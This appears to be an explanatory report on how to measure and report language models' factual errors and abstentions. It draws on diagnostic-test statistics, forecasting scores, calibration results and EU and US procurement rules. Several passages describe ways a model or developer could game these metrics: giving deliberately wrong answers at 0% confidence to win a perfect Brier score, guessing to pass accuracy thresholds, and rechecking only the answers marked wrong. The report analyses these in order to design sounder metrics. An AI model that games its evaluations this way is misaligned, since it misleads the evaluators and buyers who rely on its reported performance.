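On FreshQA, the ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by recall. But the original benchmark labelled a FreshQA question unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those labels, a model with more recent training data might correctly answer a question labelled unanswerable. The samples also appear small, with about 100 questions in FreshQA.

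*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to answer from supplied documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B did about equally well on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, Claude abstained 79% of the time and Qwen 24%.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions let the model abstain.

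| Model | Abstained when no option was right | Answered when the right option was there | Rise in abstention when it was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 2% | 100% | 2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 94% | 4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47% | 64% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT Astra | 74% | 37% | 11 points |

The first two columns of figures are sensitivity and specificity. The last is their sum minus 100, which is zero for a test that does no better than chance. The rise averaged only 5 points across the eight models, so they were poor at noticing that the right answer was missing. Only the rises for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

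Astra's abstentions may still have been useful. Judging from the published scores, when the right option was listed, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time, while Sol was right about 58% of the time and wrong about 42%. Reporting accuracy alone would put Sol far ahead. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on these questions as false, but Astra probably didn't know many of the answers. Feng and colleagues would approve of abstaining if the model would otherwise have been wrong.

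Readers also need to check the denominator of abstention recall. Wilcox and colleagues follow a definition from the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), whose denominator also includes answerable questions the model answered wrongly. Fable 5.1's recall is about 39% by that definition and 47% by Kirichenko and colleagues' definition. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting separate abstention rates for questions that call for abstention and for answerable questions.

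Reporting both rates also shows when a model has raised its recall just by challenging more premises, sound or false. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a model told to check each question's premise challenged sound premises as well as false ones.

### Net benefit

A doctor can't judge from sensitivity and specificity alone whether a test is worth using, because that also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses a measure called net benefit that accounts for those harms.

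The calculation starts with the probability of illness at which a doctor would begin treatment. A doctor who treats at 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for every ill patient treated, so each unnecessary treatment counts against the test by a quarter of a point. For a threshold *t* and N patients:

- Net benefit = (ill patients treated / N) − (healthy patients treated / N) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

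The table applies this to the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity when 10% of patients are ill. Figures are in points per 1,000 patients.

| Treatment threshold | Treat those who test positive | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 91 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 68 | −125 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −800 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values against the threshold. This test is worth using at thresholds between just over 1% and 50%. Treating everyone is better below that range, and treating no one is better above it.

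For a language model, giving an answer corresponds to treating a patient. A correct answer takes the place of a necessary treatment, and a wrong answer that of an unnecessary one. The answering threshold is L / (1 + L), so *t* / (1 − *t*) equals L, and the formula becomes:

- Net benefit = accuracy − L × error rate.

This is the formula used earlier to compare models. At L = 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored −56 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA, which is its net benefit at a threshold of 75%. Treating no one corresponds to always abstaining, which scores zero.

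Medical decision curves usually start from a probability for each patient, so the group receiving treatment changes with the threshold. But a model card with a single accuracy and error rate describes one fixed set of answers. A developer would need a confidence value for every answer to draw a full decision curve.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A diagnostic test has an intended population, such as adults with blood in their urine. The FDA asks companies to report results for that population separately from results for other people. A general chatbot has no intended population, and benchmark questions aren't a sample of what its users ask. A buyer that tests models on its own questions comes closer to the medical standard.

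Medicine also has reference standards, the best available ways of establishing whether someone is ill. Where none exists, the FDA tells companies to report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. When an AI grades answers without an answer key, the error rate is closer to a percent agreement. Even an answer key can be doubtful. For example, AI models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, and no expert reviewed them. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a nine-cell table for cases where both the test and the reference standard can be inconclusive. This table could suit questions with disputed answers.

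The FDA also warns against rechecking only the results that disagree with the comparison method. A developer would make this mistake by reviewing only the answers marked wrong and correcting the key wherever the model was right. The developer would never recheck wrong answers that the grader had accepted, so the model's score could only rise.

Medicine has a regulator that can question a company's figures before a test goes on sale, as well as journals that can demand a checklist. Reporting has still been incomplete:

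| Studies reviewed | Reporting found |
|---|---|
| 1,156 diagnostic studies, in 22 reviews from 2005 to 2011 | 35% adequately reported inconclusive and missing results |
| 74 studies of point-of-care ultrasound | An average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD 2015 items |
| Studies of depression screening tools | 76% inadequately reported how they handled missing data |

The first row comes from Shinkins and colleagues, who found that the figure ranged from 0 to 66% across reviews. The second comes from *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, which found that only 5 of the 74 studies mentioned following STARD. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* also found that 70% of the studies did not adequately explain their choice of cutoffs.

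Checklists seem to help, since *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* cites evaluations that found more complete reporting in the years after STARD appeared. But vague items are hard to enforce. The reviewers of the ultrasound studies agreed only moderately on which items a study had reported. Shinkins and colleagues cite an evaluation in which users of another checklist found its item on uninterpretable results hard to apply. A rule requiring AI developers to publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would be easier to check than one asking them to describe how they handled abstentions.

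## Scoring stated confidence as forecasters do

When a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, a farmer with hay to cut may act on it while a commuter ignores it. Similarly, if a language model states a probability with each answer, such as "1987, 60% confident", instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, each user can decide how much confidence to require before accepting an answer. Evaluators can also score a single test run under any error penalty, whereas a test with a stated scoring rule needs a new run for each penalty.

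A model can attach any confidence number to an answer, so testers need a way to score those numbers. Meteorologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and 0 if not. The two most common scores are:

- The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)².
- The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) if *y* is 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) if *y* is 0.

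Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Some publishers use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.

Both are proper scoring rules. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports *r*. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)² and is lowest when *r* is 0.7. The table compares the two proper scores with the absolute error, the distance between *p* and *y*.

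| Reported chance, when the true belief is 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The absolute error isn't a proper score, because a forecaster who wants to minimise it should claim to be certain even when unsure. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty most, since a single wrong forecast at 100% makes the average infinite. Testers who use it usually cap the stated probabilities just short of 0% and 100%.

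### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues credit this definition to the statistician Philip Dawid. They contrast it with the weaker requirement that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

A forecaster can easily meet even the stricter version without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Ann forecasts 30% every day. Ben forecasts 60% on 40 days, 24 of them rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of them rainy. Cora picks out the same 40 days as Ben but forecasts 100% on them.

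In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let *f*ₖ be the probability stated in group *k*, *o*ₖ the share of its days with rain, *n*ₖ the number of days in it, N the total number of days, and *o* the overall share with rain. Then:

- Calibration error = sum of *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² / N
- Resolution = sum of *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² / N
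- Base uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)
- Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Base uncertainty depends only on the weather.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0% |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 | 29% |
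| Cora | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.214 | −2% |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone plan. Cora can tell the days apart as well as Ben can, but her overconfidence worsens her score slightly more than this ability improves it. Anyone who knows her record can easily correct for the overconfidence by reading her "100%" as 60%, whereas no such relabelling would help Ann.

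The last column is the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to a baseline's. The baseline here is a forecast of the long-run frequency of rain, which is what Ann gives. A Brier score means little without a baseline. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, someone who forecasts 1% every day gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0099 but a skill score of zero.

A reliability diagram shows the calibration part by plotting how often the event happened against the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Cora's point for "100%" would be far below it, at 60%. A good diagram also shows how many forecasts each point represents, because a point based on six days may be off the diagonal by luck. Ann's diagram would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal, so a reader shouldn't judge a forecaster by this diagram alone.

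The US National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts publishes skill scores and reliability diagrams for its probability forecasts. AI developers could publish both for a factuality test.

### What one score assumes about error prices

A proper score rewards honesty, but different proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently because they weight errors differently. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) summarises Schervish's 1989 result that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, assuming that people set the best threshold for their costs.

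Suppose a person protects against rain whenever the forecast is above a threshold *t*. They lose *t* when they take an unnecessary precaution and 1 − *t* when they are caught unprepared, which makes *t* the right threshold. The table shows how much such people would lose over the 100 days by following each of the three forecasters.

| Threshold | Ann | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 8 | 8 |
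| 50% | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 14 |

A Murphy diagram plots these costs at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues proposed the name and traced such charts in weather forecasting back to 1955. The area under each forecaster's line is half their Brier score. Ann and Cora have nearly the same Brier score, but hardly any user should be indifferent between them, because Cora is better at thresholds between 10% and 60% and Ann is better above 60%.

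One forecaster is at least as good as another under every proper score only if its line is never higher than the other's. This may be rare. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 events, using artificial data modelled on a public forecasting survey, and found this relationship in only 3 of the 45 pairs. One forecaster had the lowest line over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some thresholds. In real data from 186 quarters, a survey of professional economists predicted US recessions better than a statistical model did at every threshold, though the gap was clearly larger than chance only at low thresholds.

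*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the weight that common scores place on each threshold, *t*. The last column below expresses these weights in terms of the error penalty, L, where *t* = L / (1 + L).

| Score | Weight on threshold *t* | What this means for L |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Equal | Half the weight is on L below 1, and a tenth on L above 9 |
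| Logarithmic | 1 / (*t*(1 − *t*)) | L from 1 to 10 counts as much as L from 10 to 100 |
| Accuracy of yes-or-no calls | All on 50% | Only L = 1 counts |

The accuracy in the last row is the share of correct calls when every forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". It isn't the accuracy that model cards report.

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights "pathological" and propose that testers choose weights to match the harm mistakes realistically cause. Their criticism of the logarithmic score is convincing, because that score puts unlimited weight on cases where one kind of mistake does almost no harm. Equal weights are easier to defend when a tester knows nothing about the users. A developer whose model serves millions of people would struggle to choose one set of weights for them all, for the same reason it can't choose one L. Ehm and colleagues note that weather centres are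 often in this position, and recommend the diagram for such cases.

Calibration error is different in that no set of weights reproduces it, as Schneider and colleagues prove. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every day and has no calibration error. Another says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one, and has a calibration error of 40 points. But nobody would do worse by following the second forecaster, and anyone who acts when the chance of rain passes some threshold between 40% and 60% would do better. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

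### Testing language models' stated confidence

When OpenAI launched SimpleQA in 2024, it published what amounts to a reliability diagram. It asked each of four models for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, then plotted accuracy against confidence. Answers with higher confidence were right more often, but all four models were overconfident. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

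OpenAI also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model repeated an answer with how often that answer was correct. For o1-preview, the two rates were close. A model can therefore be well calibrated on one measure of confidence and overconfident on another.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions and reports calibration beside accuracy. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). The calibration error is the root mean square gap between average confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Its square is therefore the calibration part of Murphy's split.

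A model's Brier score can't be lower than its squared calibration error, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The table compares that minimum with the score the model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, as Ann does. The figures for the last two models are Scale AI's from February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

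| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Lowest possible Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first three models' stated confidence had negative skill, no matter how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6's could have had positive skill only if it separated them almost perfectly. A buyer who took these percentages at face value would have done better to use the model's average accuracy instead.

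Calibration error can fall because a model is right more often, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 24 points and calibration error fell by 22, which is about what would happen if confidence had not changed. GPT-5's calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is only 23 points higher, so its confidence probably fell.

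On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, whose latest update note is from September 2026, two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The 51% error implies negative skill. The 20% error is the lowest on the board, where every other listed error is at least 34%, but it doesn't show whether the model has skill. A model that stated 66% confidence on every question would also have an error of about 20%, and its confidence would not help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

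Scale Labs calls calibration an important metric but ranks the models on its leaderboard by accuracy. For Sonnet 5.5, a recent entry, it lists 46.12% accuracy but no calibration figure.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key. According to the encyclopedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The September note announces a version of the test cleaned up with the help of outside experts.

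#### How the test and the prompt change the result

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on this benchmark than its predecessors. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checked whether o3's confidence was informative by replacing each model's stated confidence with random numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
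|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

o3's confidence was no better calibrated than random numbers, to within chance, and the other two models' was much worse. Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its calibration error was low mainly because its confidence was spread over the whole range, which lowers the average, and on a very hard test any model can cut its error by stating lower numbers.

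The result reverses on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. There, o1 stated 100% confidence on nearly every problem and had a calibration error of only 4%, because it was right 96% of the time. o3 was right slightly more often but had an error of 24%, because it was underconfident. When Han and colleagues added a request to explain the confidence score, o3's error fell to 9%, even though it didn't give an explanation. Calibration figures, like accuracy figures, therefore need to be reported with the test and the exact prompt.

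#### Two counterexamples

Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if its answers are all wrong, and the maximum error, 100%, if they are all right. They add that withholding the wrong answers may be better than giving them with 0% confidence, since some users disregard low-confidence warnings.

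The Brier score has the same problem, as the table shows with a third model added.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, 0% confidence | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always right, 0% confidence | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Always right, 100% confidence | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Weather forecasters all predict the same rain, but each language model predicts whether its own answers are right. A model can make its predictions easier by giving worse answers. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. It could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

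Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy removes this incentive. The 60% answer now scores an average of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, and the absurd one scores 0. The difference also measures a user's gain from relying on stated confidence. Suppose a user accepts only answers whose stated confidence is above a threshold *t*, gaining 1 − *t* for each correct one and losing *t* for each wrong one. The user's average gain is (1 − *t*) × accuracy, minus the penalty plotted in a Murphy diagram. Moon points out this link between the two kinds of score. Adding up the gains over all thresholds, with the equal weights used in the Brier score, gives accuracy minus the Brier score. The first two models in the table both score zero because no user with a threshold above zero would accept any of their answers.

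Like any single number, this one doesn't separate knowledge from calibration, and it gives little weight to users with a very high L. A developer could instead use the same answers and confidence values to plot the gain at every threshold.

### Skipped questions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have to compare people who answer different questions. Averaging each person's Brier score over the questions they chose would reward people for choosing easy ones.

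Suppose a tournament has 50 easy questions, on which the typical forecaster scores 0.05, and 50 hard ones, on which the typical score is 0.25. Dana answers all 100 and beats the typical forecaster on both kinds. Eli answers only the easy ones and does worse than the typical forecaster on them.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average over questions answered | Average lead over the typical forecaster, with skips as zero |
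|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 | +0.020 |
| Eli | 0.08 | Skipped | 0.08 | −0.015 |

Eli has the better plain average, although Dana did better on every kind of question they both answered. The forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open avoid this problem by comparing each forecaster with others on the same question. When a Metaculus tournament entrant skips a question, it adds zero to their total, the same as if they had matched the other forecasters.

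Accuracy when answering has the same flaw as the plain average. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%, so their figures of 55% and 72% cover different sets of questions. A tester could compare the two models only on the questions both answered, but that would leave out most of the cases where Claude's caution helped or hurt.

Scoring models relative to one another, as forecasting tournaments do, would be awkward in a model card, because a model's score would change whenever the tester added a competitor. A zero for skipping a question would also mean something different. When a tournament entrant skips, readers still have the other entrants' forecasts, but a person whose chatbot abstains may have no other answer.

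The simplest solution is to ask every model for a best guess and a probability on every question. If a model still declines, the tester can keep the question in the total and score it as zero on the metric "accuracy minus Brier score", the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

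## What regulators and public buyers can require

Developers mostly decide whether to publish error and abstention rates. A law or a purchase contract can require them to, and several rules in the European Union and the United States already require companies to document how well their AI systems perform. But a table that gives only accuracy would satisfy most of these rules, and some don't require a factuality result.

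### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act directly requires accuracy only for "high-risk" systems. These include certain systems used in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in regulated products such as MRI scanners. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, but a company that builds a high-risk system on the same language model has to comply.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". The Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy that "can be expected" and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it.

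Neither article requires suppliers to report error or abstention rates, but the Act's broad use of "accuracy" weakens any argument that one accuracy figure is enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term means how well a system does the job it was designed for, and that the Commission has told standards bodies not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. An error rate can therefore be a "relevant accuracy metric". The Act doesn't prescribe a metric or minimum score, but the supplier must justify its choice. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system" among the contents of the technical file.

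Suppose two systems help a benefits office decide whether applicants are eligible, and each passes the cases it can't decide to a caseworker.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong | 1% | 9% |
| Passed to a caseworker | 9% | 1% |
| Wrong results in 50,000 applications | 500 | 4,500 |

Both suppliers could declare an accuracy of 90%, but System B's supplier would struggle to explain why that metric was appropriate, since it hides 4,000 additional wrong results. A recital in the Act's introductory text also supports fuller reporting, urging suppliers to describe performance in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

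Article 13's wording about foreseeable circumstances may be more useful than its wording about metrics. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 63% to under 2%. A supplier that knows its system's abstention rate depends this much on the prompt should have to tell the organisation deploying it.

Most suppliers will assess their own compliance, so a weak justification may go unchallenged until a national authority asks for the file. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

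#### When the duties start

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It adds that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work.

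#### The standard on accuracy

European standards are voluntary, but once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. A standard could therefore determine in practice whether suppliers report errors and abstentions.

A European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is being drafted. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as setting out terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives a start date of 4 August 2026, about 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, agreed to speed up delayed AI standards by letting them skip a final vote if an earlier consultation was favourable,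 which they called "an exceptional and temporary measure".

An international standard on ways to evaluate the accuracy of language-processing systems, ISO/IEC 23282, may matter more for language models. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as still under development. The sheet also shows that the European committee has published its quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work and not how often its system is wrong.

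Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to set out how suppliers should choose and document metrics, while leaving suppliers to decide which errors are acceptable. Such a standard could still require them to report the number of correct answers, errors and abstentions, without limiting how many errors are allowed. The Commission could also act before the standard is ready, because Article 15 directs it to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy.

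### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must disclose different information depending on who asks.

| Who receives the information | What the developer must provide | Factuality results |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Technical documentation, on request | Evaluation results, with no test specified |
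| Companies building on the model | Information about capabilities and limitations | Not mentioned |
| The public | A summary of the training content | Not required |

It is unclear which models need documented evaluation results under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* page says the documentation must include a model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation". But the detailed list in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* mentions evaluation results only for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Developers of those models must also describe their evaluation criteria and metrics. An accuracy-only table would give a result and a metric, so it could satisfy the wording if the developer also explained how it looked for the model's limitations.

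Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form covers the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. It has no field for accuracy, errors or any other evaluation result, so a developer could complete it without disclosing how often the model answers factual questions wrongly.

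The code's safety chapter does deal with evaluations, but the four risks it singles out don't include ordinary factual errors. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Developers that have signed the code must give companies building on their models the information those companies request and need to understand the model's relevant limitations, normally within 14 days (Future of Life Institute, *Transparency Chapter*). A company making a legal research tool could use this to ask for the error and abstention rates behind a published accuracy figure. The developer might object that the figures are confidential, or that the company doesn't need them. The second objection would be hard to sustain if the company's own product were high-risk, because the company would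 need to declare that product's accuracy. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation, so other buyers may never see the answer.

The Commission can fill the gap without a new law, because Article 53 of the Act lets it amend the lists of required information as technology develops. It could add the numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions to those lists. It can also specify measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", although the article singles out computing power and energy use for this.

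### What US agencies must ask for

The US government has more direct control over the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its demand for political neutrality got most of the attention, but its "truth-seeking" standard also requires models bought by agencies to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

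An accuracy figure can't show whether a model acknowledges uncertainty, as the order requires. That duty covers gaps in the available information, not gaps in what the model has learned. When a model invents the winner of a well-documented award, reliable information exists but the model lacks it. The answer would break the order's duty to be truthful, but arguably not its duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

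An agency therefore needs two kinds of test. Answerable questions, like those in SimpleQA, show how often the model guesses wrongly. Questions with missing information or false premises, like those in AbstentionBench, are closer to what the order says about uncertainty.

#### The budget office's list

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum issued in December, tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask every language model supplier for at least:

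- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources that help customers use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles.

The memorandum observes that cards often include benchmark scores, but doesn't specify which ones. A card with an accuracy-only table would pass.

When the intended use calls for it, agencies may ask for more, including any system instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete. They may also ask for benchmark scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Because of the word "or", a supplier could report accuracy alone. Even then, comparing scores on the two kinds of question would be informative if the supplier explained its grading. The best reply to an ambiguous question may be to ask what the user means, and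 a grader could count that as correct, as an abstention or as a failure.

The memorandum tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. Error counts don't reveal such data, but an agency that buys through a reseller may still have difficulty getting them, because the reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

These rules don't apply to national security systems. Unless the budget office extends it, the memorandum expires in December 2027, nine days after the EU's first high-risk duties begin.

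#### How one department wrote its contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how an agency can drop a requirement when it turns these principles into contract terms. The May letter to its contracting staff repeats the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty in a list of definitions. But the clause that suppliers sign defines truth-seeking as an orientation toward "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations" and doesn't mention uncertainty.

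The letter also says that requests for bids should include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds". A minimum accuracy alone could lead an agency to choose the worse supplier. Suppose a department requires at least 75% and receives two bids:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 76% |
| Wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Abstained | 24% | 4% |
| Meets the 75% minimum | No | Yes |

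Supplier B wins even though it makes ten times as many errors as Supplier A. Supplier A could qualify by making its model guess whenever it would have abstained, even if only one guess in 20 were right. At that rate, its accuracy would rise to 75.2% and its error rate to 24.8%.

The phrase "performance thresholds" allows the department to set a better requirement, such as an error rate of at most 5% and answers to at least 70% of questions. Supplier A would pass, but Supplier B would fail, as would a model that abstained on every question. The contract should also specify the number of test questions. To show with 95% confidence that its true error rate was below 5%, a supplier could make at most 38 errors on 1,000 questions.

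Other parts of the clause are stronger. Suppliers must document "known limitations and failure modes", including subjects on which the model is less reliable. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't meet that requirement. Suppliers must also warn the department before making changes likely to affect factuality, and check their compliance at least once a year unless the department sets another schedule. The department can withhold payment if a supplier doesn't fix a breach. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its national laboratories.

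### Federal guidance and California's law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement standards for the US government. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of accuracy measures, and recommends documenting the test method alongside the result. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

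Both documents are voluntary, so a developer can still publish a table that reports only accuracy. An agency can make NIST's advice binding by including it as a condition of a contract. The Department of Energy's letter already directs suppliers to follow guidance under the risk framework, though this instruction appears in a section on cybersecurity.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but concerns catastrophic risks rather than factual accuracy. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release one, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers such as help with biological weapons. Its ban on false or misleading statements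 concerns those risks and how the developer handles them, so it would not normally apply to a misleading hallucination rate. A developer could also comply with the law without publishing any factuality result.

### Enforcement over accuracy claims

Regulators can act against false figures without an AI law, because consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive advertising. Authorities have used it against companies that published figures about their AI products.

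Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and settled with it in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement requires Pieces to define any such metric it advertises and explain how it was calculated.

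To judge a claim that the rate of severe hallucinations is below one in 100,000, a reader needs to know what the company counted as "severe" and whether it counted summaries or individual statements. The reader also needs to know how the company measured the rate, because so low a rate is hard to prove. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 cases without finding a severe hallucination to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was that low.

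The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built the tool to classify academic writing, and independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

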